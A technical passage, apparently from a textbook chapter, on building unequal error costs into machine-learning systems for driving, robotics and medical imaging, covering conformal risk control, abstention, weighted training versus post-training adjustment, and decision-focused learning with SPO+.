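A miss rate counts each hazard as either caught or missed, but some errors are partial. A system that outlines a tumour may find most of it and leave out an edge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to limit the average of such a loss. The engineer runs the trained system on *n* labelled examples, known as the calibration set, and adjusts a setting *λ* that makes the output more cautious. For a tumour, a higher *λ* marks more pixels. If *R*(*λ*) is the average loss on the calibration set, *B* is the largest possible loss and *α* is the limit, the method chooses the smallest *λ* for which

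*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(*λ*) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The second term allows for the next case having the maximum loss, *B*. With 1,000 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 0.1, the average calibration loss can be at most 0.0991. A larger *B* requires more data. If the worst error has a loss of 1,000 and the limit on average loss is 1, the system needs at least 999 examples, even if it makes no errors on them.

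Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps, growths in the gut that can become cancerous. They set the limit on missed pixels at 10% of a polyp's pixels, used 1,000 images for calibration and tested on another 781. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the system missed 9.87% of the pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. With that spread, the miss rate exceeded 10% in many of the divisions, which the guarantee allows because it applies only to the average.

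The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. Missing a tenth of every polyp and missing one polyp in ten completely give the same average, although the second is probably much worse for patients. Similarly, if 5% of journeys are at night, a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians by day and all of them at night could have an average miss rate of 9.75%, within a limit of 10%. Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for each condition, if they know which conditions matter and have enough data. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average loss in the worst cases, but keeps the same main assumptions.

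One assumption is exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration examples and the new case does not depend on their order. A new city or a new camera can violate this assumption. Engineers can reweight the calibration examples if they know how the mix of inputs has changed, but they seldom know this in advance.

The method also assumes that more caution never increases the loss. This holds for missed pixels, but not for the total loss from driving, because a car that brakes for every shadow may cause rear-end collisions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the assumption fails, the true loss can exceed the limit and reach almost its maximum possible value. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that many losses from actions have no suitable setting to adjust, and instead controls how the system chooses its actions.

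### A cost chosen to leave no misses

Engineers sometimes set a limit first and then search for a cost that meets it. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated robot arm that had to avoid stacked cargo. The researchers trained a small neural network on 5,792 labelled samples to separate safe from unsafe positions. A controller then adjusted the arm's planned movements to keep it within the area the network had marked safe. The researchers set the cost of marking a safe position unsafe at 1 and varied the cost of marking an unsafe position safe.

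| Cost of marking an unsafe position safe | Unsafe samples marked safe | Safe samples marked unsafe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 | 97.25% |
| 2 | 19 | 157 | 96.96% |
| 5 | 1 | 314 | 94.56% |
| 6.92 | 0 | 387 | 93.32% |
| 10 | 0 | 482 | 91.68% |

The researchers chose 6.92 because it was the smallest cost that left no unsafe sample marked safe. In the simulation, the arm reached its target without a collision, but it hit the cargo when they removed the unequal costs. This comparison supports weighting the two errors differently, but it does not show that a collision is 6.92 times as bad as an unnecessary detour. The unsafe area expanded three times during the simulation, and the researchers reset the cost to 5.32, 3.66 and then 4.45, although hitting the cargo had not become less harmful.

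The zero in the table is also weak evidence about other positions, because it comes from samples the network had trained on, and the researchers had chosen the cost to produce it. If the roughly 1,565 unsafe samples had been new and random, finding no misses among them would have given 95% confidence that the true miss rate was below about 0.2%.

Hu and colleagues use a geometric argument to extend the safety check to positions between the samples. The network's safety score can change only by a limited amount over a given distance, so the network must also mark a zone around each unsafe sample as unsafe. If the score at a sample is 0.1 below the boundary and can change by at most 2 per metre, the zone has a radius of 5 centimetres. When these zones cover the whole unsafe area, the network cannot mark any of it safe. To use the argument, engineers need to know how far any unsafe point can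 be from the nearest sample, which is difficult for an obstacle that the sensors have only partly detected. The guarantee for the arm's movement also requires that the controller always has a safe movement available.

### Leaving a case undecided

A system can also abstain, for example by passing an X-ray to a specialist. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain. If a wrong label has a cost of 1, a correct label has a cost of 0 and abstaining has a cost of *d*, the classifier should abstain when the probability of its most likely label is below 1 − *d*. With *d* = 0.1, it should give a label only when it is at least 90% sure.

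When errors have different costs, the system should compare the expected cost of abstaining with that of each other action. Suppose that missing a cancer costs 9, an unnecessary biopsy costs 1, and abstaining, which here means asking a specialist who is always right, costs 0.3. If a patient's probability of cancer is *p*, the expected costs are 9*p* for doing nothing, 1 − *p* for a biopsy and 0.3 for the specialist. Asking the specialist is best when *p* is between 3.3% and 70%. At 5%, for example, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.45, a biopsy 0.95 and the specialist 0.3.

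If the specialist misses one cancer in ten, the expected cost of asking rises to 0.3 + 0.9*p*, and the range of *p* in which asking is best shrinks to between 3.7% and 37%. A designer who assumes specialists are perfect will therefore refer too many patients to them.

Many systems abstain when their confidence is low, whichever label they favour. Kang and Mussmann found that this generally reduced normalized excess cost on the remaining cases. But a rule based only on confidence would not help with the bag and the child, because the classifier is 99.5% sure that the object is a bag. A moving car also cannot leave the case undecided, because it keeps moving while it waits for help. Slowing down can serve a similar purpose to abstaining by giving the sensors more time. At the earlier costs of 0.2 for a bag and 20 for a child, slowing to walking pace is the best action when the probability of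 a child is between about 0.02% and 3.8%.

### When the costs are disputed or wrong

People may disagree about how serious an error is when it affects them differently. Unnecessary braking delays a car's passengers, while a failure to brake can injure a pedestrian. A patient with young children may want a biopsy even at a low risk of cancer, while an older patient may prefer to avoid one. A doctor can discuss with each patient what level of risk justifies a biopsy, but a car's developers cannot ask every pedestrian when it should brake.

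One reply to the objection that the costs are unknown is that any decision implies a ratio between them. Vickers and colleagues point out that if nobody can say whether a 40% risk of cancer is high enough for a biopsy, the prediction cannot guide the decision. Designers can avoid false precision by checking whether the decision changes over a range of plausible ratios. In the hypothetical prostate study, using the test is better than giving everyone or no one a biopsy if the risk threshold for a biopsy is anywhere between about 7% and 31%. Doctors can therefore disagree about whether a missed cancer is 3 or 13 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy and still agree to use the test.

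Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, compared using a prediction model to choose whom to biopsy with biopsying everyone or no one. Their data came from 740 men, 192 of whom had prostate cancer. They estimated that the risk of cancer at which most men would choose a biopsy lay between 10% and 40%. A threshold of 50% seemed unlikely, because it would make an unnecessary biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. The model had a higher net benefit than either alternative across the whole 10% to 40% range. They also warn that the result can be too optimistic if researchers evaluate a model on the same patients they used to build it.

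The same check works for a single decision. If the probability that the object is a child is 0.005, braking is better than driving on when hitting a child is more than 199 times as bad as braking for a bag. Braking is therefore the better choice whether the true ratio is 1,000 or 100,000.

Nearer the threshold, a wrong ratio does matter, and underestimating it can be more serious than overestimating it. Suppose the true ratio is 1,000. A car that uses 100 will sometimes drive on when it should brake, which can increase the expected cost of an encounter by as much as 8.9. A car that uses 10,000 will sometimes brake when it should drive on, which adds at most 0.9. This favours overestimating the cost of hitting a child, within limits. If encounters where a hazard is very unlikely are common, the small costs of unnecessary braking could add up to more than the occasional large costs of failing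 to brake.

Costs that depend on the scene need a formula instead of a fixed table, and that formula could use the car's speed and the object's position. But these inputs also come from the perception system, so if the system places an object in the wrong lane, it can assign the wrong cost even when the label is correct. Designers should therefore vary the inputs as well as the ratio when they check whether a decision changes.

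Sometimes a range of costs doesn't determine which of two actions is better, but a third action is better than both across the whole range. Suppose the probability of a child is 0.0005, and people put the cost of hitting one at between 500 and 5,000. Assume that slowing to walking pace still has a cost of 0.2 if the object is a bag, and 2% of the collision cost if it is a child.

| Cost of hitting a child | Drive on | Brake | Slow to walking pace |
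|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Slowing down has the lowest expected cost at every figure in the range, so the people who chose 1,000 and those who chose 5,000 do not need to agree on the cost of hitting a child before the car can act. If the car could only brake or drive on, the two groups would want different actions.

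## Applying costs during training or afterwards

Once designers have chosen the costs, engineers can apply them during training or afterwards. In weighted training, engineers put the costs into the loss function, so some errors carry a larger penalty while the network learns. In adjustment afterwards, they train the network in the ordinary way and apply the costs to its probabilities when the system has to act. The bag-and-child example used adjustment afterwards.

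### Two formulas with the same ideal answer

Weighted training usually gives each class one weight. If an image belongs to class *y*, and the network gives that class a probability of *p*y, the weighted cross-entropy loss is

loss = −*w*y log *p*y

With a weight of 1,000 for children and 1 for bags, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 693 for a child and 0.693 for a bag.

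Adjustment afterwards applies the same weights to the output of an ordinary network. If that network gives class *y* a probability of *q*y, the adjusted value is

*w*y *q*y / Σ *w*k *q*k, summed over all classes *k*

For an object with a 0.005 probability of being a child, the adjusted value for "child" is 5 / (5 + 0.995), or 0.83. A system that picks the class with the highest adjusted value will treat this object as a child, as it will any object whose original probability of being a child is above 1/1001, the threshold from Elkan's formula. The adjusted value is only for choosing an action, since the object is still 99.5% likely to be a bag.

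A perfect learner would give the same outputs whether costs are applied during training or afterwards. Suppose a group of images look identical and a share *q*y of them belongs to each class *y*. If *w*y is the weight for class *y* and *p*y is the network's output for it, the group's average weighted loss is −Σ *w*y *q*y log *p*y. Dividing this by the constant Σ *w*k *q*k does not change which outputs are best, and it gives the ordinary cross-entropy for a group whose shares are the adjusted values, *w*y *q*y / Σ *w*k *q*k. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs equal the shares, so the best outputs under weighted training are the adjusted values. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this result. If the network has learned the ideal outputs, dividing each weighted output by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to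 1 recovers the original probabilities.

Real networks are trained on limited data for a limited time, and their structure is sometimes too simple for the task. Weighting errors by their cost during training can then change what the network learns, and the results can differ from those of applying costs afterwards.

### A test on X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues tested a common assumption among engineers that a network will do best on the costs people care about if it trains on those costs. They used chest X-rays and CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. In most of their comparisons, one class had 99 times the weight of each other class. They trained networks with and without the weights, five times each, and adjusted the outputs of the unweighted networks afterwards. They then measured the weighted loss of both on test images, as well as classification utility, which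 gives credit for each correct label in proportion to its weight.

The X-ray data consisted of 91,324 images, 70% of them for training. The table shows averages over the five runs.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
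| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Every X-ray class, in proportion to its rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (10 classes of photograph) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (100 classes of photograph) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

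For pneumonia, adjusting for costs after training reduced the weighted loss by 7% and raised utility by 6%, and the weighted loss was lower at every stage of training in every run. Averaged over the runs, the weighted loss was lower in all seven comparisons, but utility did not improve for cardiomegaly or infiltration and barely improved for cats. Utility changes only when a predicted label changes, so better probabilities do not always raise it.

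The costs still have to be applied either during training or afterwards. On the pneumonia task, unweighted networks with no adjustment did worse than weighted ones. The advantage of adjustment may be smaller for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake. When three of the four authors earlier trained networks only to detect pneumonia, the difference between the methods was statistically significant but small.

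### Choosing an output and learning a distinction

Autor and colleagues explain their result with an idea from economics. A loss function gives the network an incentive to choose and an incentive to learn. The incentive to choose determines which output is best given what the network has learned. The incentive to learn is the amount by which the loss falls when the network learns to tell more images apart. Weighting the loss corrects the incentive to choose but can weaken the incentive to learn.

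Suppose half the images in a group show pneumonia, and the network cannot tell which, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. It then learns to split them into two equal groups, one with 90% pneumonia and the other with 10%. The unweighted loss falls by 53%. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the best output is already 0.99 before the split, and becomes 0.999 for one group and 0.92 for the other. Because the outputs change so little, the weighted loss falls by only 31%. Raising all the weights together does not help, because engineers would have to make the training steps smaller to compensate.

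At low probabilities the comparison can reverse. If 1% of a group has pneumonia, and the network divides it into equal groups with rates of 2% and 0%, the ordinary loss falls by 12% and the weighted loss by 32%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Only about 0.3% of their training images showed pneumonia, so a weaker incentive may not be the whole explanation for the pneumonia result. Uneven training steps could also have contributed. The network trained on batches of 16 images, and only about one batch in 20 would have included a case of pneumonia. That case would have had far more influence than the other 15 images together. The experiments did not separate these two possible causes.

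### How weights lose their effect

With long enough training, the weights may stop mattering. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 10,000 photographs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, a higher weight on dogs led networks to label more of the test images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the weights had no clear relationship to the share of images labelled as dogs. Networks with different weights agreed about as often as networks with the same weights but different random starting points.

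This happens because weights affect which errors a model makes when it cannot avoid them all, and a large network can eventually label every training image correctly. A straight line through two overlapping groups, by contrast, must put some points on the wrong side, so weights continue to affect where the line goes.

Training does not stop reducing the loss at that point, because the network can still make its outputs more extreme. Consider two training examples, one from each class, with the boundary between them. Let *m*1 and *m*2 be their margins, which measure how far each is on the correct side, and let *M* be the sum of the margins. If the first example has weight *w* and the margins are large, the weighted cross-entropy is close to

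*w* e^(−*m*1) + e^(−*m*2)

For a fixed *M*, this is lowest when *m*1 − *m*2 = log *w*. A weight of 256 therefore makes the first example's margin 5.5 larger than the second's. When *M* is 10, the first example has 78% of the total margin. But *M* keeps growing during training, and by the time it reaches 1,000, the first example has only 50.3%, so the boundary is almost exactly halfway between the two.

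Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights affect how quickly training approaches the final boundary, but not where that boundary is. Progress can be very slow. Their upper bound on the remaining gap is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the bound can mean going from 1,000 steps to a million. If no straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights still affect where the final boundary is.

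Engineers often stop training long before the weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. The most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas engineers usually train BERT for three or four passes on such tasks. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect by limiting how extreme the outputs could become. With L2 regularisation, how much the weights matter depends on the size of the penalty, which engineers normally choose for other reasons. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve the effect. Removing some examples of one class, instead of reducing their weight, changed the final network.

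*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment on a smaller scale and found that the effect of weighting had disappeared after about 230 passes through the training data. L2 regularisation restored part of the effect only when the two classes were equally common in the training data.

This problem is separate from the one in the X-ray experiments. Autor and colleagues' networks reached their best results within the first ten passes, while the weights still had a clear effect.

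### Keeping the weights effective

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the weights' fading effect to cross-entropy, which shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. They proposed a loss that shrinks more slowly, as 1/*m*^*α* for a chosen *α*. With *α* = 1, the loss for the two examples above is roughly *w*/*m*1 + 1/*m*2, which is lowest when *m*1/*m*2 is the square root of *w*. A weight of 256 then gives the first example 94% of the total margin, however large *M* becomes.

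Wang and colleagues used weights to correct for rare classes rather than unequal costs, but both kinds of weight enter the loss in the same way. They trained networks to fit every training image, on one dataset with ten cats for every dog and another of celebrity faces with some very small groups. The new loss with weights had up to 9% higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy. Their theory for a linear classifier suggests that the usual weights are too small. If one class is ten times as common as the other, the rare class should have a weight of about 1,000 when *α* = 1. Larger weights also helped in the experiments with networks. Leaving out images from the larger groups was a strong alternative. The comparison did not include an ordinary network with a different decision threshold.

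Another approach is to keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer on new examples. The last layer is a linear classifier, and it often cannot separate the new examples perfectly, so weights still matter. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the weight that gives the lowest error on whichever class has the higher error. If the rare class makes up a share *π* of the examples, and *δ* is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples, the best weight for the rare class is

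(1 − *π*)/*π* + ((1 − *π*)/*π* − 1) × *δ* / (2*π* − *δ*)

The first term is the usual ratio of class frequencies. If one example in five is from the rare class, that ratio is 4, but the best weight is 7 with five examples per input. With fewer than 2.5 examples per input, no weight is large enough to equalise the two error rates.

The formula assumes a squared-error loss and bell-shaped data, so Stromberg and colleagues also tested it on photographs. Most inputs to the last layer carried little information, so the researchers counted only the few combinations of inputs that accounted for nearly all the variation. There were three such combinations for recognising straight hair, which 21% of the faces had. With 20 examples, the formula raises the weight from 3.8, the ratio of the class frequencies, to 5.3, and the larger weight gave a much lower error on the worse class. With 1,000 examples,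 the ratio was not the best weight either, perhaps because the test images differed slightly from the retraining images. The study compared weighting with leaving out examples, but not with moving the threshold, which can also equalise two error rates.

### Grading mistakes by category

A single weight for "child" has the same effect whether the network mistakes the child for a cyclist or a bag. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) point out that it is safer for a driverless car to mistake a lamppost for a tree than to mistake a person for one. They graded mistakes using a hierarchy in which narrow categories such as "oak" sit inside broader ones such as "plant". The severity of a mistake is the height in the hierarchy of the narrowest category that contains both the true label and the predicted one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,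 newer networks made far fewer mistakes than older ones, but their mistakes were about as severe.

Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two ways to include the tree in training. Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the probability of a label into steps, such as the probability that an object is a plant and the probability that a plant is an oak. It gives more weight to errors at the broader steps. Soft labels replace the single correct answer with a set of target probabilities, so an image of an oak also has a small target for "beech" and a smaller one for "lamppost".

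*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) found that networks trained in these ways mostly made extra mild mistakes, while the number of severe ones stayed about the same. The usual measure did not show this because it averages severity over mistakes only. If one network makes 100 mistakes with an average severity of 5, and another makes the same 100 plus 100 more with a severity of 1, the second network is clearly worse but has a lower average severity of 3. The hierarchy-trained networks were also poorly calibrated.

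Karthik and colleagues instead trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy and applied the costs at test time. Their system chooses the label *k* with the lowest expected cost,

Σ *C*kj *p*j, summed over all classes *j*

where *C*kj is the severity of predicting *k* when *j* is true. Suppose a network gives an object a 0.4 probability of being a tree, 0.3 of being a pedestrian and 0.3 of being a cyclist. Confusing the two kinds of road user has a cost of 1, and confusing either with a tree has a cost of 2. The expected cost is 1.2 for "tree" and 1.1 for "pedestrian" or "cyclist", so the system will not choose "tree", although it is the most likely label.

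This method greatly improved the ranking of the networks' best few guesses with little loss of accuracy, but it often left the first guess unchanged. Karthik and colleagues proved that costs taken from a tree cannot change the first guess when its probability is above 0.5, and modern networks often assign probabilities that high. Other kinds of costs can change the first guess even then, as in the bag-and-child example.

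A hierarchy of categories is also a poor guide to danger. It penalizes mistaking a child for a bag only as much as the reverse. And if it groups people and trees as living things, it treats mistaking a person for a tree as a milder error than mistaking a lamppost for a tree.

### Weighted training in medical imaging

*Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) introduces a loss for medical images that penalises missed malignancies more than false alarms. It multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that depends on the true label and the network's current best guess. The factor is 20 if the network labels a malignant case benign, 5 if it labels a benign case malignant, and 1 if the guess is correct or confuses two conditions in the same group. For the brain scans, any tumour counted as malignant.

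They compared this loss with focal loss, a common method that gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly. They used two kinds of network, ResNet and the newer vision transformer (ViT).

| Images | Network | Malignant cases missed, focal loss | Malignant cases missed, new loss | Accuracy, focal loss | Accuracy, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | ResNet | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
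| Brain scans | ViT | 0.20% | 0.10% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Breast tissue | ResNet | 2.95% | 2.36% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Breast tissue | ViT | 0.89% | 0.59% | 54.8% | 47.8% |
| Prostate tissue | ResNet | 9.07% | 6.23% | 63.6% | 69.3% |
| Prostate tissue | ViT | 10.69% | 0.81% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| Skin lesions | ResNet | 39.41% | 18.24% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Skin lesions | ViT | 43.32% | 24.10% | 76.3% | 69.0% |

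The new loss reduced the share of missed cases wherever there were any to reduce, but it lowered accuracy in six of the eight comparisons. On skin lesions, the ResNet missed 56 malignant cases instead of 121 and raised 252 false alarms instead of 176. At a cost of 20 per missed case and 5 per false alarm, the total cost of these errors falls from 3,300 to 2,380.

A lower threshold for "malignant" might have achieved the same result. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates compared their method with four other loss functions, but not with a tuned threshold or a cost-based decision rule. Weighting each class by its rarity, without regard to danger, already reduced missed skin cancers to 25.73%. A fairer test would be to add up an ordinary network's probabilities for all the malignant conditions, lower the threshold until the network also raised 252 false alarms, and count the cancers it still missed.

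The new loss may also have less effect as training goes on. Its factor is above 1 only while the network's guess is in the wrong group, so once the network gets every training image right, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy again.

### Weighted training in robot navigation

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) included a different threshold. The study simulated 2,000 journeys by a wheeled robot and trained classifiers to predict failures in the next five seconds. It assigned a cost of 1 to straying from the path, 5 to a near miss and 25 to a collision. Each example's training weight was 1 plus twice its cost, so a near miss had a weight of 11. No collisions occurred in the main simulation, so the severe failures were all near misses.

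Logistic regression, a linear method, gained the most. Its recall, the share of severe failures it predicted, rose from 0.851 to 0.985. The recall of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rose only from 0.994 to 0.999. This difference is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's account. A linear model cannot fit all the examples, so weights affect which errors it makes, while a more flexible model makes few errors with or without weights.

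Part of the gain for logistic regression came from raising more alarms.

| Logistic regression | Recall of severe failures | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classes balanced by frequency | 0.851 | 0.143 |
| Threshold moved | 0.918 | 0.237 |
| Weighted by cost | 0.985 | 0.333 |

Because the false-positive rates differ, the table does not show whether weighting is better than moving the threshold. A lower threshold would also have raised both recall and false alarms. Ferzana made one comparison at equal false-positive rates, between these weights and a version that also increased with speed, closeness to obstacles and sensor uncertainty. The more elaborate version had a recall of 0.998 at its own threshold. When both had a false-positive rate of about 0.333, its recall was 0.986, compared with 0.984 for the simpler weights, so almost all of its advantage had come from a higher false-positive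 rate.

The area under the ROC curve supports the same conclusion. It is the probability that a classifier ranks a random failure above a random non-failure, so it does not depend on the threshold. With cost weights, it fell from 0.943 to 0.934 for logistic regression. However, it includes mild failures, so the ranking of severe ones may still have improved.

Whether the extra alarms are worthwhile depends on how common failures are. In an average test set, weighting reduced the cost of missed failures from 1,940 to 313 and added about 1,140 false alarms, so it lowered the total cost only if each false alarm cost less than about 1.4. But the study had discarded about eight in nine of the uneventful examples before testing. With those examples included, weighting would have added about 10,300 false alarms and lowered the total cost only if each cost less than about 0.16.

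Ferzana also ran 600 journeys with a less cautious controller, and 108 of them ended in a collision. Weighting raised both the share of collisions predicted, from 0.850 to 0.966, and the false-positive rate, from 0.235 to 0.413. Ferzana did not test a moved threshold on these journeys.

### When to use each method

Applying costs after training is usually the better starting point for a flexible network with reasonably calibrated probabilities. In Autor and colleagues' tests, it did at least as well on average as applying them during training, and, as Bishop noted, engineers can change the costs without retraining.

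Weighted training is more likely to help when the model is too simple to fit all the data. Moving a linear classifier's threshold only shifts its boundary, whereas weighted training can also rotate it. Weighted training is also useful when the system outputs only a label, because there is no probability to adjust afterwards. With a large network, engineers need to check that the weights still have an effect at the end of training.

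Applying costs after training can fail if the classifier is poorly calibrated, as it did when an overconfident classifier reported a tenth of the true probability that a child was present. Long training makes overconfidence more likely, because a network that has fitted all its training data can keep reducing the loss by making its outputs more extreme. Recalibrating the classifier or searching directly for the best threshold can help, but both need enough examples of the hazard.

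Weighted training deliberately skews a network's output probabilities, so engineers should not apply the costs again afterwards. Suppose a network is trained with a weight of 1,000 on children, and the planner treats its outputs as ordinary probabilities and brakes whenever the output for "child" is above 1/1001. The car will then brake when the true probability of a child is only about one in a million.

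## Training perception on the quality of the decision

Weighted training requires someone to decide in advance how much each kind of prediction error should count. Another approach is to run the planner during training and penalise the network by how much worse its prediction makes the planner's action. Designers still have to decide how bad each outcome is, but the planner determines which prediction errors lead to it. This approach, called decision-focused learning, comes from operations research, which studies problems such as routing and stock control, so most of the theory concerns forecasts of costs and travel times. Researchers working with cameras and lidar apply the idea more loosely.

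### Decision loss

A driver must choose between two roads using only forecasts of their travel times. Today the first road takes 10 minutes and the second takes 11. One model forecasts 15 and 16 minutes. Its mean squared error is 25, but the driver correctly takes the first road. Another model forecasts 10.6 and 10.4 minutes. Its mean squared error is only 0.36, yet the driver takes the second road and loses a minute.

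Decision loss is the extra cost of the decision a prediction leads to, compared with the best decision available. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, defined it for planners that choose the action with the lowest total cost. If *c* is the list of true costs, *ĉ* is the list of predicted costs and *w*(*ĉ*) is the action the planner chooses from the prediction, then

decision loss = *c* · *w*(*ĉ*) − *c* · *w*(*c*)

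For the two roads, *c* is (10, 11), and *w* is (1, 0) for the first road and (0, 1) for the second. The forecast of 15 and 16 has a decision loss of 10 − 10 = 0, and the forecast of 10.6 and 10.4 has a decision loss of 11 − 10 = 1.

Accurate predictions still guarantee good decisions. Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (June 2026) gives a general bound on decision loss in terms of prediction error. In the two-road case, if both forecasts are within half a minute of the truth, the driver loses at most a minute. But good decisions don't require accurate predictions, since forecasts of 150 and 160 minutes would also send the driver down the faster road.

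Prediction error and decision loss also differ in the example of the bag and the child. If the true probability of a child is 0.005, a classifier that reports 0.9 is badly wrong, but the car brakes and the decision loss is zero. The overconfident classifier that reported 0.0005 was much closer to the truth, but the car doesn't brake and the decision loss is 5 − 0.995 = 4.005.

### Why the gradient disappears

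In each training step, the model predicts the costs, and the planner finds the best action under those predictions. The training software then compares the true cost of that action with the true cost of the action that would actually have been best. It works backwards through the calculation to find how each model parameter affected the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

The comparison requires knowing how every available action would turn out. Traffic records can supply the travel times for both roads, but when a car brakes, no record shows what would have happened if it had driven on, so engineers have to simulate or estimate it.

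Working backwards requires a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each prediction changes. If the model raises its forecast for the second road from 10.4 minutes to 10.5, the driver still takes that road and still loses a minute, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the model. Where the two forecasts are equal, the loss jumps between 1 and 0, and the gradient is undefined. Liu shows that this happens whenever a planner chooses among a finite set of options. Averaging the loss for a given forecast over many possible travel times does not help, because the choice of road depends only on the forecast.

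### Substitute losses

Researchers therefore train on substitutes that have a useful gradient. The best known is SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas designed so that it is never lower than the decision loss:

SPO+ = max over *w* of (*c* − 2*ĉ*) · *w* + 2*ĉ* · *w*(*c*) − *c* · *w*(*c*)

If the first of two roads is faster by *g* minutes, this simplifies to

SPO+ = max(0, *g* + 2(*ĉ*1 − *ĉ*2))

The forecast of 15 and 16 has an SPO+ loss of 0, and the forecast of 10.6 and 10.4 has a loss of 1.4. The gradient for the second forecast is 2 for the first road and −2 for the second, so training lowers the first prediction and raises the second. With a step size of 0.1, the forecasts become 10.4 and 10.6, which already favour the correct road, but the loss is still 0.6. Another step changes the forecasts to 10.2 and 10.8 and reduces the loss to zero. The SPO+ loss is zero only when the prediction for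 the correct road is lower than the other by at least half the true difference between the roads.

Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss, given unlimited data and a model that can output any prediction. Their main conditions are that the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average, and that a single action is best at the average costs. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) extended the analysis to limited data.

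Rare, severe hazards break the symmetry condition, and SPO+ can then recommend the wrong action. Let *d* be the predicted cost of driving on minus the predicted cost of braking. Over many objects that look alike, 0.5% of which are children, the average SPO+ loss is

0.995 × max(0, 1 + 2*d*) + 0.005 × max(0, 1,000 − 2*d*)

This is lowest at *d* = −0.5, so the car drives on, although braking has a much lower expected cost. Between *d* = −0.5 and *d* = 500, each bag and each child push the prediction equally hard in opposite directions, and bags are far more common. The car would brake only if a child were more likely than a bag, which is the rule that maximises accuracy. Ordinary least-squares regression would predict the average costs, 5 for driving on and 0.995 for braking, and the car would brake.

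Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, propose a substitute that follows the decision loss more closely. Let *V*(*ĉ*) be the predicted cost of the action that looks best. Their substitute shifts the prediction a little in the direction of the true costs, and then the same distance the other way:

loss = (*V*(*ĉ* + *hc*) − *V*(*ĉ* − *hc*)) / 2*h*

As *h* shrinks, this approaches the true cost of the chosen action. With *h* = 0.3, the forecast of 10.6 and 10.4 gives (13.6 − 7.1)/0.6 = 10.83, which is between the true times of the two roads, and the gradient again moves the forecast towards choosing the first road. For a forecast of 16 and 15, the result is exactly 11 and the gradient is zero, so training can get stuck when the forecast is badly wrong. SPO+ does give a gradient for this forecast, but its loss is 3, while the driver loses only one minute.

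SPO+ and most other substitutes also require the planner to solve its problem again for every gradient, which can be very slow when the problem is large. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) avoids this. Multiplying all the predicted costs by the same positive number never changes the decision, so the paper's loss trains the model to predict only their relative sizes. It also gives more weight to examples with large true costs. The method cut training time by orders of magnitude, with decisions about as good as those from competing methods. In the example of the bag and the child, it amounts to training with a weight of 1,000 on the child and 1 on the bag, so it would lead the car to brake.

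### When training on decisions helps

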